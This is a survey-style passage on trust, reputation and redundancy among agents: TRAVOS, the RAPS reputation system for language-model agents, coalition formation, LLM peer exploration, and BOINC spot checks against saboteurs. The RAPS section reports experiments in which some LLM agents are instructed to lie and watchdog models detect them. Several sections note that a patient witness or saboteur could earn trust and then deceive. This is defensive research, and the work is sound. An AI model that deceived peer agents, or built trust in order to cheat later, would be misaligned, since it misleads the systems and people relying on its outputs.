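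### How TRAVOS discounts a witness

TRAVOS estimates each witness's accuracy by comparing its earlier opinions with the results that the customer later saw. Suppose a witness reports 14 successes and 4 failures, which implies an estimate of 0.75. The model divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, for example five of 0.2 each, and finds the one that contains this estimate, here 0.6 to 0.8. It then finds all the witness's earlier opinions in that interval, about any agent, and counts how many of the customer's jobs with those agents succeeded.

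These counts produce another beta distribution, and the witness's accuracy, *ρ*, is the share of that distribution that lies within the interval. *ρ* is 0.54 if 7 of 10 such jobs succeeded and 0.97 if 70 of 100 did, because the customer has much better evidence in the second case that the witness's opinions are right.

The customer next moves the opinion towards complete ignorance, which corresponds to an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the witness's report implies an estimate *E* and a standard deviation *s*, the adjusted values are:

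*E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)*

*s′ = 0.289 + ρ(s − 0.289)*

Finally, the customer finds the numbers of successes and failures that would produce these adjusted values, and adds them to its own record. For the report of 14 successes and 4 failures, the results are:

| Results after similar opinions | Accuracy | Successes that count | Failures that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
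| 7 of 10 jobs succeeded | 0.54 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 70 of 100 jobs succeeded | 0.97 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 of 10 jobs succeeded | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A new witness's report of 18 jobs therefore counts as about one job, and a witness with a poor record has almost no influence. Because the adjustment is applied to the standard deviation, it reduces the weight of reports covering many jobs the most. If a witness's accuracy is 0.5, a report of 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures counts as about nine jobs.

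The method works without identifying why an opinion was wrong. An honest witness may receive better service than the customer does, which makes its true opinions a poor guide for this customer. But TRAVOS discards some useful information. It ignores a witness that always reports the opposite of the truth, although anybody who knew this could learn as much from that witness as from an honest one.

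### Testing the model against liars

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose probabilities of success ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They measured the average error in a customer's estimates of the providers' reliability. A customer that always guessed 0.5 would be wrong by about 0.25 on average.

The customer could consult 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true records, noisy witnesses added random errors, and liars reversed their estimates, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A customer that fully believed the liars would have an average error of about 0.5, twice the error from guessing. In each group, the witnesses were all accurate, all noisy, all liars, or half accurate and half one of the other kinds. Teacy and colleagues averaged the results for each group over 50 independent runs.

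An experiment compared TRAVOS with the beta reputation system, including its filter for unusual ratings. The customer had no experience of the providers, so it depended entirely on the witnesses. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the beta reputation system. Its errors shrank as the customer gained experience of the witnesses, while the beta reputation system's errors stayed the same because it doesn't learn which witnesses to believe. With half the witnesses lying, both systems did better than guessing 0.5. When all of them lied, both did worse, but TRAVOS was misled less.

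The beta reputation system had a small advantage over TRAVOS when all the witnesses were noisy and the customer had dealt with each of them fewer than ten times. The random errors averaged out to zero, so pooling the reports and discarding the extreme ones was enough. TRAVOS did slightly worse because it gives little weight to witnesses with little track record.

Another experiment compared direct experience, witness reports and a combination of the two. When half the witnesses were liars and the customer had dealt with each witness ten times, adding their reports temporarily made its estimates worse than using its own experience alone. This effect disappeared after 20 dealings with each witness. A customer therefore needs some experience with its witnesses before their reports are worth using.

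The simulated liars lied every time, which made them easy to detect from past results. A cleverer witness could give honest opinions until the customer trusted it and then lie about one valuable contract. The providers' behavior also stayed the same over time, an assumption Teacy and colleagues call unsafe. If an agent with 80 successes and 20 failures breaks down and fails ten times in a row, its estimated reliability falls only from 0.79 to 0.72.

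### When everyone trusts the same agent

According to Yu's *Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (2013), most research on trust between agents has focused on estimating reliability accurately. But even accurate estimates can lead customers to overload the best agent if many use them at once. Suppose three agents have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and each can finish ten jobs before the deadline. If 30 customers with one job each all choose the best agent, it successfully completes 9.5 jobs on average and 20 are late. If they divide the jobs equally among the three agents, 27 succeed on average.

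The overload also distorts the estimates. If customers count late jobs as failures, the best agent succeeds in only 9.5 of 30 jobs, and a customer that knew only these results would estimate the agent's reliability at about 0.33. The customers may then all move to the second agent and overload it. Sharing opinions makes this more likely because it leads customers to agree on which agent is best.

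*A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2013) proposes that the trusted agents themselves should help prevent overload. Each agent decides which incoming requests to serve based on its current situation, so that its reputation doesn't suffer from delays it can't control. The method treats these choices as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent solves its own part of a joint problem within limits such as its capacity. In simulations, the method made near-optimal use of the agents' combined capacity and produced significantly higher total welfare than earlier methods.

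*Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2016) later compared this method with several others in a simulation that used the trust relationships between 10,476 members of Epinions, a consumer review website. Agents earned money only for correct results delivered on time. The best performer was a new method that also let agents pass tasks on and raise their prices when busy.

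When the workload approached the network's full capacity, agents earned about 70% as much as under the new method, whether customers chose them by reputation or ignored reputation and spread tasks equally. Under the 2013 method, they earned 75–80% as much. Reputation alone therefore gave no clear advantage over equal shares at this load, while letting agents refuse work helped somewhat. The new method's larger lead is harder to interpret because only that method let agents pass tasks on.

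A simpler approach is to subtract an agent's workload from its reputation. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Management for Improving Collective Productivity in Crowdsourcing*, rank workers by the following index:

*index = σ × r − q*

Here *r* is the worker's reputation, calculated with a version of the beta method, *q* is the number of tasks waiting, and *σ* determines how much reputation counts. Suppose one worker has a reputation of 0.95 and 15 tasks waiting, and another has a reputation of 0.70 and 5 tasks waiting. If *σ* is 20, their scores are 4 and 9, so the less reliable worker gets the next task. If *σ* is 100, their scores are 80 and 65, so the more reliable worker gets it. Workers with a score of zero or less get no new tasks.

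A higher *σ* improves expected quality but allows longer queues. Yu and colleagues prove that expected quality falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/*σ*, while the upper limit on average queue length grows in proportion to *σ*. If *σ* is so high that the best workers start to miss deadlines, total output falls. They also tested the method in a game in which 1,144 people allocated tasks over more than 9,000 sessions. It outperformed the human players more than 80% of the time under common workloads.

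Trust alone is therefore a poor basis for allocating work when agents have limited capacity. An agent's chance of finishing the next job on time depends on how many jobs it already has, and its past record may come from quieter periods. A centre that assigns all the tasks can account for each agent's capacity. Customers that choose separately need some sign of how busy each agent is, such as a refusal, a higher price or a published queue. But refusals can also bias the records, because an agent that turns down difficult jobs may look more reliable than it is.

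### Reputation among language-model agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to networks of language-model agents. Its system, RAPS, has no central orchestrator. Each agent declares what kind of work it handles, and RAPS passes every message to agents whose declarations match its content. Agents may join, leave or misbehave, as in an ad-hoc computer network, where machines connect without fixed infrastructure.

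Each agent has a watchdog, which can be another language model call, that checks the output the agent receives from a partner. The watchdog records a 0 if the output is useful and consistent, and a 1 if it finds a problem such as a factual error. The agent adds these results to a beta distribution that starts with one imaginary observation of each kind. A high score means a high rate of misbehaviour, and the agent sends no messages to partners that score 0.7 or more.

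Unlike TRAVOS, RAPS gradually discounts old evidence. In the experiments, the system multiplied the existing counts by 0.9 before adding each new result. A new partner starts with a score of 0.5, which rises to 0.68 after one bad output and 0.77 after two, so two bad outputs in a row exclude it if the agent has no other evidence. The total weight of first-hand evidence levels off at ten observations. The system therefore responds quickly when a partner changes, but its estimate of a steady partner never becomes very precise.

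An agent can also ask witnesses for their counts, which it reduces by a fixed factor and adds to its own. It first compares each witness's estimate with its own current estimate and allows for the uncertainty in both. If the difference is too large, the agent lowers its trust in the witness, and it ignores the report unless it already trusts that witness. (As printed, the rule for identifying trusted witnesses seems to be reversed: failed comparisons raise a witness's score, yet a high score counts as trusted.)

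TRAVOS compares a witness's opinions with later results, whereas RAPS compares them with what the agent already believes. RAPS is quicker because the agent doesn't have to wait for results. But in RAPS, a witness that correctly warns of a change in a partner's behaviour may lose trust because it disagrees with an outdated belief.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and instructed some of the agents to lie. The share of correct answers was:

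| Honest agents | Lying agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

With three liars among five agents, the other systems in the comparison answered between 15.0% and 32.0% of the questions correctly. The accuracy of a system with a central orchestrator fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when the orchestrator was the only liar. RAPS could withstand a majority of liars because each agent relied first on its own checks, whereas a filter that discards unusual opinions would have discarded those of the honest agents. When all the agents were honest, the reputation system changed the result by only two questions.

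These results show that the reputation system as a whole works well against obvious liars, but no experiment tested the witness reports separately. The reports may have contributed little, because the published algorithm resets all scores for each new question and the experiments allowed at most five rounds of messages by default. Agents therefore had little time to build records worth sharing. Most of the protection probably came from the watchdogs, which may find it harder to detect a plausible mistake in a long piece of work than a lie about a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable at the start, before agents have enough evidence about one another, and suggest carrying scores over from earlier sessions.

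## Choosing partners while still learning how good they are

An agent learns about a partner only by working with it or hearing from others who have. A customer that drops a contractor after two bad jobs gets no more first-hand evidence, so its own estimate of that contractor stays the same even if those jobs were not typical. TRAVOS estimates reliability from whatever record exists, but an agent that will need partners many times must also decide which partners to learn more about. It may do better to hire the partner that looks second best, because the job will show more about how good that partner is.

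A coalition is a team whose members divide what it earns. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (2004) proposed a model of how agents choose coalition partners while still learning how good they are. Their *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (2010) gives the fullest account of it.

### Hidden types

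In each round of the model, agents form teams, each team carries out a project, and its members see the result. Each agent has a type, which represents its abilities. It knows its own type and assigns a probability to each possible combination of the others' types. A project's chance of success depends on the team's types and on which project the team picks. The agents know these chances, so they only have to learn one another's types.

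Chalkiadakis and Boutilier give the example of a good carpenter who needs an electrician and has two candidates, here called A and B:

| Electrician's type | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Carpenter's belief about A | Carpenter's belief about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A successful ambitious project pays 1,000, a successful moderate one pays 500, and a failure pays nothing. With B, the carpenter expects the ambitious project to bring in (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 540, and the moderate one 415. With A, the carpenter expects 430 from the ambitious project and 400 from the moderate one. The best choice for a single round is the ambitious project with B.

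Suppose that project fails. The carpenter multiplies its belief in each type by the chance that the project would fail with an electrician of that type, which gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It now believes that B is good with probability 0.22, medium with 0.39 and bad with 0.39. An ambitious project with B is now worth 370, so A looks like the better partner. The carpenter's beliefs about A haven't changed, because agents see only their own team's results.

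An agent learns more about a partner from some projects than from others. A success on the ambitious project would have raised the carpenter's belief that B is good from 0.5 to 0.74, but a success on the moderate project would have raised it only to 0.54, since even bad electricians usually succeed at the moderate project.

### When partners disagree about a team's worth

Suppose B knows that it is bad and that the carpenter is good. B then expects 100 from the ambitious project and 350 from the moderate one, while the carpenter expects 540 and 415. They disagree about what the team is worth and which project it should take on, so an agreement in the model has to specify the project and each member's share, as well as the team's members. The shares are fractions of the project's earnings because nobody knows that amount in advance.

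B could tell the carpenter its type, but Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out that agents usually have a reason to exaggerate their abilities. Their agents learn only from results, which avoids dishonest reports but also ignores anything that agents reveal while they negotiate. For instance, if B insisted on the moderate project, the carpenter could guess that B isn't very good.

These disagreements make it harder to say when a division into teams is stable. In game theory, a division is in the core if no group of agents could leave and do better together. When beliefs differ, the definition has to specify whose beliefs count. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier mention three versions of the Bayesian core (weak, strong and strict) and define the first two. A set of agreements is in the weak Bayesian core if no group has an alternative that every member, judging by its own beliefs, expects to be better.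 It is in the strong Bayesian core if no agent can find an alternative that it expects to leave itself better off and its new partners no worse off.

Suppose the carpenter does ambitious projects with A for equal shares, and so expects 215 per round, while B works alone for 200. The carpenter expects an ambitious project with B to earn each of them 270, so the current arrangement is not in the strong Bayesian core. But B, knowing that it is bad, expects only 50 from that project and would refuse. By B's own estimate, no other project or split that the carpenter would accept gives B 200. If no other group has a better option either, the arrangement is in the weak Bayesian core.

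Sometimes no stable division exists. Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, give a condition that guarantees one and a method for checking small cases. Even a stable division may be poor, because it depends on what the agents currently believe.

### What a trial is worth

An agent that works with a partner gets a payoff and learns about the partner's reliability. Suppose an agent has a partner known to succeed with probability 0.7, and meets a new one whose probability of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The new partner's average chance of success is 0.5 (the beta estimate for an agent with no record), so trying it once lowers the chance of success on that task by 0.2.

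If one trial revealed the new partner's true probability, the agent would keep the new partner if that probability was above 0.7. This happens 30% of the time, and the average improvement is then 0.15, so each later round would gain 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 on average. Four later rounds would gain 0.18 and five would gain 0.225, so even a perfectly informative trial needs at least five later rounds to make up for its expected loss.

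Real trials reveal much less. One success raises the estimate of the new partner only to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single result would make it the better choice. Two successes in a row raise the estimate to 0.75. Suppose the agent gives the new partner a second trial only if the first succeeds, and keeps it only if both do. The agent loses an average of 0.2 on the first trial and 0.033 on the second, which takes place half the time, for an average total loss of about 0.217. Both trials succeed one time in three, and the agent then gains 0.05 per round, so the average gain is 0.017 per round. The plan therefore takes 13 further rounds to break even.

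The agent can do better by continuing to watch the new partner and dropping it if later results are bad. Working backwards from the last round shows that, under the best plan, the first trial is worthwhile only if at least ten more rounds follow.

An agent that always picks the partner with the highest current estimate would never try the new partner. If the new partner's true probability were 0.9, the agent would lose 0.2 in every round and never find out. An unlucky start can have the same effect. A partner that succeeds nine times in ten may fail its first job, which lowers the agent's estimate to 1/3. An agent that doesn't explore won't give that partner another job, so, like the pessimistic agents in a joint project, it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

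### Approximating the best plan

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier define the long-term value of an agreement as the expected value of:

*r × R + γ × V(B′)*

Here *R* is what the project earns, *r* is the agent's share, and *V(B′)* is the value of entering the next round with the updated beliefs *B′*. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent can't choose its team alone, so to calculate *V* it has to average over all the agreements it might end up with. The exact calculation is far too large to carry out in practice, so they compare five approximations:

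- The myopic method considers only the next project's payoff.
- The most-likely-type method treats each partner as if it certainly had its most probable type. The carpenter would assume that B is good and expect 800 from the ambitious project instead of 540.
- One-step lookahead adds the value of one further round, played with the updated beliefs.
- The value-of-perfect-information method, or VPI, adds what the agent would gain in one round if the project revealed its partners' true types.
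- The last method applies the VPI calculation to the values from one-step lookahead.

VPI uses the reasoning behind the 0.045 in the worked example to score the new partner at 0.5 + 0.045 = 0.545, compared with 0.7 for the known one. An agent using VPI would therefore never try the new partner, however many rounds remained. For it to explore, the known partner's probability of success would have to be below about 0.59. VPI overstates what one trial reveals, but it counts the benefit of finding a better partner only once, although that partner would be useful in every later round, so how well the method works has to be tested by experiment.

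### What the simulations found

In the main simulations, five or ten agents formed companies that bid for software projects. Each agent was an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer, and knew the others' roles but not their skill. The most profitable companies had skilled members in all three roles. Each simulation lasted 500 rounds, and Chalkiadakis and Boutilier averaged the results of 30 runs. The agents started with either uniform beliefs, in which all skill levels were equally likely, or misleading beliefs, in which wrong skill levels had a 70% probability.

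The table compares rewards in the last 50 rounds with those of agents that knew everyone's type. In these runs, the agents negotiated at length before each project:

| Method | 5 agents, uniform beliefs | 5 agents, misleading beliefs | 10 agents, uniform beliefs | 10 agents, misleading beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Most likely type | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Myopic | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |
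| One-step lookahead | 29% | 27% | 40% | 43% |
| VPI with lookahead | 29% | 26% | 42% | 46% |

VPI did best in three of the four cases and suffered little from misleading beliefs. The most-likely-type method did extremely well with five agents and uniform beliefs, where there were few skill levels and results indicated them clearly, but its share fell by more than half when the initial beliefs were misleading. Myopic agents had trouble building up a company. They earned no more in pairs than alone, so they had little reason to form the pairs that could have grown into profitable teams of three.

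With ten agents, looking one step ahead performed worse than not looking ahead. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier attribute this to the method's strong assumptions. To predict future agreements, an agent has to guess what the others believe without seeing the results that shape those beliefs, a guess that VPI doesn't require.

Agents could perform well without knowing much about each other. In the simulations with ten VPI agents and misleading beliefs, each agent held beliefs about the other nine, making 90 cases in total. In 82 of them, the agent still gave the other's true type a probability of at most 50% after 500 rounds. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, explain that agents are often right not to learn about unpromising partners, because they would probably lose more by finding out than they would gain.

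Stability was also a poor indicator of performance. With five agents, lengthy negotiation and either set of initial beliefs, none of the 30 VPI runs settled in the Bayesian core. Yet the VPI agents earned substantially more in total than agents who stayed in a division that was stable under their initial beliefs.

Knowing agents' types also helps when the work changes. In another simulation, five bandits spent 400 rounds on small crimes, mostly suited to pairs, and then 100 rounds in which three of them could rob a train if they had identified one another. VPI agents earned the most in both phases, even when they didn't know which tasks were coming. The bandits could not have worked out who belonged in the larger gang from a record of successes at small crimes alone.

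In each simulation, all the agents used the same method, and the problems were too large to compare VPI with the best possible plan. But there is some evidence from a tougher setting. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report that Teacy, the lead author of the TRAVOS paper, and others adapted VPI to choose information providers, and that this version far outperformed all the finalists of the 2006 and 2007 Agent Reputation and Trust competitions.

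### Do language models explore their partners?

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave language models a simple version of the problem. In each of 50 rounds, a model had to delegate an arithmetic question to peer A or peer B. Each peer had a fixed probability of answering correctly, which the model didn't know. The prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how many answers were right, and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The task tests whether a model gathers enough evidence about its peers, rather than how well it uses a reliability it has been told.

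For comparison, the researchers used a standard exploration rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound. It picks the peer with the highest value of:

*success rate + √(log t / n)*

*t* is the round number and *n* is how many times the rule has already picked that peer. Suppose that by round 20, A has answered 9 of 15 questions correctly and B has answered 2 of 5. Their scores are 1.05 and 1.17, so the rule picks B despite its lower success rate, because five questions are weak evidence.

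Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, along with GPT-4 and GPT-5. When peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%, UCB mostly chose A but kept trying B. The language models tended to choose A in nearly all 50 rounds or almost none, and often stayed with the worse peer.

Always picking the less accurate peer would lose only five correct answers on average in this case, and 50 rounds are too few to detect such a small difference reliably. The results with a larger difference are more informative. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen still often sent nearly every question to A. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but also tended to settle on one peer too early. Newer models may do better.

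A further experiment examined what kind of help Qwen needed. The peers were right 60% and 40% of the time, and a run counted as locked in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| Who chose the peer | Runs locked in to the worse peer | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the ordinary prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
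| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB alone | 0.0% | 9.8 |

Qwen could follow a sound exploration rule once a program did the arithmetic. Knowing the formula helped, but Qwen didn't apply it reliably.

### Letting an algorithm choose the peer

Choi and colleagues propose MACE, an algorithm that chooses which peer each language model consults. The models first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model reads one peer's answer and may revise its own. MACE predicts how useful each peer will be from that peer's past results, the round, and how much the peer's answer differs from the model's own and from the other models' answers. Like UCB, it adds a bonus for peers whose usefulness is uncertain. It learns by comparing the revised answers with the correct ones, so it needs a set of questions with known answers.

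The researchers tested MACE on questions it hadn't learned from, and compared it with prompting the models to explore, choosing peers at random, and always consulting the same neighbour. The share of correct final answers, averaged over all the models in the group, was:

| How models chose peers | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 26.9% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| Prompted to explore | 24.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
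| Random | 23.8% | 57.6% | 43.9% |
| Same neighbour | 24.7% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

The group tested on Math500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions) consisted of GPT-5 and three much weaker models. Most of MACE's gains came from the weaker models, presumably because they consulted GPT-5. On GPQA, the group's average remained below what GPT-5 scored before any discussion, which was over 60%. MACE therefore improved the exchange of answers, but anyone who already knew that GPT-5 was the best model could have just used its answers.

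When prompted to explore on GPQA, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 rounds. This choice was reasonable at first, because Qwen was the most accurate of the three weaker models before the discussion, with 35% of its answers correct in the learning phase. The researchers nonetheless call Qwen an apparently arbitrary early favourite. After one round, Qwen's accuracy had fallen to 24%, while that of Mistral, another of the weaker models, had risen from 10% to 46%, but GPT-5 didn't adapt to these changes.

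In the HotpotQA experiment, ten copies of Qwen each saw one passage, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. Here, by contrast, no copy was a better partner in general, because the researchers shuffled the passages for every question. Plain UCB, which ranks peers by their past results, scored 22.7% on the test questions, slightly below random choice. MACE did better because it also used the current answers. Its score fell to 19.3% without the uncertainty bonus, so it still needed to explore while learning.

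Choi and colleagues also prove that an agent that always picks the peer with the best record can have expected regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. Under simplifying assumptions, MACE's expected regret grows no faster than √*T* × log *T*, so its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Exploration helps less when the peers are alike. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4 and two smaller GPT-5.4 models, MACE had about the same regret as models prompted to explore, but higher final accuracy on new GPQA questions (76.5% compared with 72.2%). With five identical copies of Qwen on Math500, MACE scored 50.5%, compared with 49.6% for always consulting the same neighbour.

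## Duplicating work instead of relying on one agent

A centre that doesn't know which agents are reliable can give the same task to several of them. If it can recognise a good result, a single success is enough. Often it can't; for example, the only way to check a long calculation may be to do it again. In that case, an agent succeeds if it returns the right answer, and the centre has to compare the agents' answers and decide which to believe.

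The problem is acute in volunteer computing, in which members of the public let scientific projects use spare computing power on their computers and phones. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software that most of these projects use and reports about 700,000 active devices. A project's server assigns tasks to anonymous machines. *SETI@home* (2025), which describes a search of radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, attributes wrong results to overheated hardware, software bugs and volunteers who wanted credit for work they hadn't done.

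In the doctoral thesis *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) calculated how much work simple voting adds and how many errors it leaves. If 20% of the machines always return wrong answers, and those answers match (the worst case), accepting the first answer that two machines agree on leaves about 10% of accepted answers wrong. Waiting for six matching answers lowers this to 1.2% but takes about 7.5 attempts per task. Voting works much better when faults are rare. With 1% of machines faulty, requiring two matching answers leaves only 0.03% wrong. But voting at least doubles the work, even when a project needs only a small improvement in accuracy.

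### Spot checks and credibility

Sarmenta's alternative is the spot check, in which the server sends a machine a task for which the server already has the answer. If the machine gets it wrong, the server discards all that machine's earlier results in the current batch and, where possible, bans the machine. When one task in ten is a check, the total work rises by only 11%.

A machine that has passed many checks deserves more belief than a new one. Let *f* be the share of saboteurs among the machines, and suppose each saboteur returns a wrong answer with probability *s*. A saboteur passes *k* checks with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Among all machines that have passed *k* checks, the probability that the next answer is wrong is therefore:

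*f × s(1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − f + f(1 − s)ᵏ)*

The server doesn't know *s*, so Sarmenta takes the worst case. A saboteur that cheats often soon fails a check, and one that cheats rarely does little harm. The product *s*(1 − *s*)ᵏ is always below 1/(*ke*), where *e* is about 2.718, and the denominator is at least 1 − *f*. This gives a lower limit on the chance that the machine's next answer is right, which Sarmenta calls its credibility:

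*credibility = 1 − f / ((1 − f) × k × e)*

If 20% of machines are saboteurs, a machine has a credibility of 0.8 before any checks, 0.91 after passing one, 0.991 after ten and 0.999 after a hundred. The beta estimate in TRAVOS would be only 0.92 after ten successes. Sarmenta's figure is higher because it assumes that four machines in five never cheat, so its accuracy depends on the server's guess about *f*, the fraction of saboteurs.

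The formula also assumes that a banned machine stays away. If saboteurs can return under new names, Sarmenta uses 1 − *f*/*k* instead, which gives 0.98 after ten checks. This rule of thumb is based on the fact that a saboteur that cheats once in *k* tasks survives *k* checks on average.

The server then sets a required credibility and repeats each task until one answer reaches it. If two machines with credibilities *c*₁ and *c*₂ return the same answer, and no machine has returned a different one, the answer's credibility is:

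*c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))*

This is the chance that both are right, divided by the chance that they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the server requires a credibility of 0.9999 and 20% of the machines are saboteurs. It then needs seven matching answers from unchecked machines, two from machines that have each passed ten checks, or one from a machine that has passed 920. If two machines with credibilities of 0.99 return different answers, the credibility of each answer falls to just under 0.5, and the server sends the task out again.

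### Simulated saboteurs

Sarmenta simulated 200 machines working through ten batches of 10,000 tasks and averaged the results of 100 runs. A fifth of the machines were saboteurs and a tenth of the tasks were checks. To reduce the error rate to one in a million, the credibility method took about three times as long as a system with no protection. A vote that waits for a fixed number of matching answers would have taken 32 times as long as the unprotected system, and one that waits until an answer leads by a fixed number would have taken 16 times. The average error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, whatever share of their answers the saboteurs falsified. Later batches ran faster than the first because honest machines had built up good records.

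If the project can tolerate more errors, checks may be enough without voting. Even when 70% of the machines were saboteurs, checks with bans kept the error rate to about 4.5%.

In another version, every vote also counts as a check. Once an answer reaches the required credibility, the machines that gave it pass and those that gave a different answer fail. This cut the slowdown to just over 2.5, even though saboteurs could rejoin immediately under new names. Sarmenta warns against using ordinary majority votes as checks, because saboteurs could outvote honest machines and get them removed.

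The simulated saboteurs cheated at random and at a constant rate, without coordinating. A more patient saboteur could behave well until the server trusted it and then cheat, as a clever witness could in TRAVOS. The runs without bans showed slight signs of this, as errors rose but stayed below the limit when saboteurs remained long enough to carry their credibility into the next batch. Sarmenta suggests counting only a machine's most recent checks, which requires somewhat more repetition.

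### How BOINC decides what to duplicate

BOINC's basic method is to send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their outputs match. If they don't, the server sends the job to a third computer, and so on, until enough results match or it reaches a set limit. *SETI@home* reports that this halved the project's effective computing power.

BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, in which a machine's record determines how often the server duplicates its work. The server counts the machine's consecutive results that match another machine's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and the proportion falls towards zero as the count grows. Since most machines are consistently right, Anderson reports that the work per job falls from at least double the minimum to just above it. In SETI@home, trusted computers still received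 random checks, and a computer that failed one lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

The server keeps a separate count for each version of a program that a machine runs, because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics chip. Each count is an estimate from direct experience for one kind of work, as Teacy and colleagues recommended for TRAVOS. Unlike Sarmenta's method, this approach doesn't require tasks with known answers or a guess about the share of saboteurs, but it also doesn't calculate how likely each result is to be right.

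Comparing results is difficult because different processors round numbers differently, so two correct results may not be identical. Some projects accept small differences. For physical simulations, where tiny differences grow, BOINC can send all copies of a job to machines with equivalent hardware and software, or run them all with the same version of the program. The results can then be compared, but a bug in that version may produce the same wrong result on every machine, and the server would accept it.

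A cheat's result can also match other results by accident. If nearly every job has the same answer, as when a project tests whether large numbers are prime, a volunteer can return that answer without doing the work, and it will usually match an honest machine's. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return intermediate values from the calculation.

### How many workers to ask at once

BOINC can wait for one result before deciding whether to request another. *Reliably Executing Tasks in the Presence of Untrusted Entities* (Fernández, López and colleagues, 2006) considers how much a centre must spend if it has time for only one round. The task has a yes-or-no answer, and the centre pays one unit for each worker it asks. Each worker is faulty with probability *p*, which is below one half, and faulty workers always give the wrong answer. The centre wants to accept a wrong answer with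 probability at most *ε*.

They prove that no way of deciding beats accepting the most common answer. They also prove that the centre must sometimes ask at least this many workers:

*2 × (log ε / log p) − 2*

A majority of *r* replies can be wrong if *r*/2 + 1 workers are faulty, which happens with probability of at least *p* raised to that power, where *p* is the chance that a worker is faulty. If *r* is too small, this probability alone exceeds the permitted error rate *ε*. For *p* = 0.2 and an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives at least 16 workers, but a direct calculation shows that a majority vote needs 51. A centre that can request answers one at a time and stop when one has a large enough lead needs only about 16 on average, so the need for a quick decision roughly triples the number of answers needed.

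For a fixed *p*, the number of workers needed grows in proportion to log(1/*ε*), so each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about the same number of workers. The number is also inversely proportional to the chance that a reply arrives on time, so if half the replies are late, the centre has to ask about twice as many workers. To be certain of an honest majority, the centre would have to ask far more workers, such as 401 from a pool of 1,000 with at most 200 faulty ones. Fernández and colleagues suggest that BOINC could use such results to let a project's programmers specify the reliability they want instead of guessing how many copies to order.

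### Hiring a backup before a deadline

When the customer can see whether a task is finished, it doesn't need a vote, and extra agents only protect against delay. *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2011) studies this case for a customer that has a deadline, has to pay its providers, and doesn't know how long each will take.

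Suppose a task is worth 100 if it is finished within ten hours. Providers A and B each cost 20 to hire, and each finishes within five hours with probability 0.6 and within ten hours with probability 0.8. The customer has three sensible plans:

| Plan | Chance of finishing in time | Expected cost | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire A only | 0.80 | 20 | 60 |
| Hire both at the start | 0.96 | 40 | 56 |
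| Hire A, then B after five hours if A hasn't finished | 0.92 | 28 | 64 |

Hiring B at the start costs 20 but adds only 0.16 to the chance of success, which is worth 16. Waiting makes B worthwhile because the customer hires it only in the 40% of cases where A is late. With these numbers, a backup after five hours pays once the task is worth more than about 67, and hiring both agents at the start is best only above 300.

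Finding the best plan takes a long time when there are many providers and many possible starting times. *Flexible Procurement of Services with Uncertain Durations using Redundancy* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a method that finds the optimal plan and a simpler method that achieves over 99% of the optimal result.

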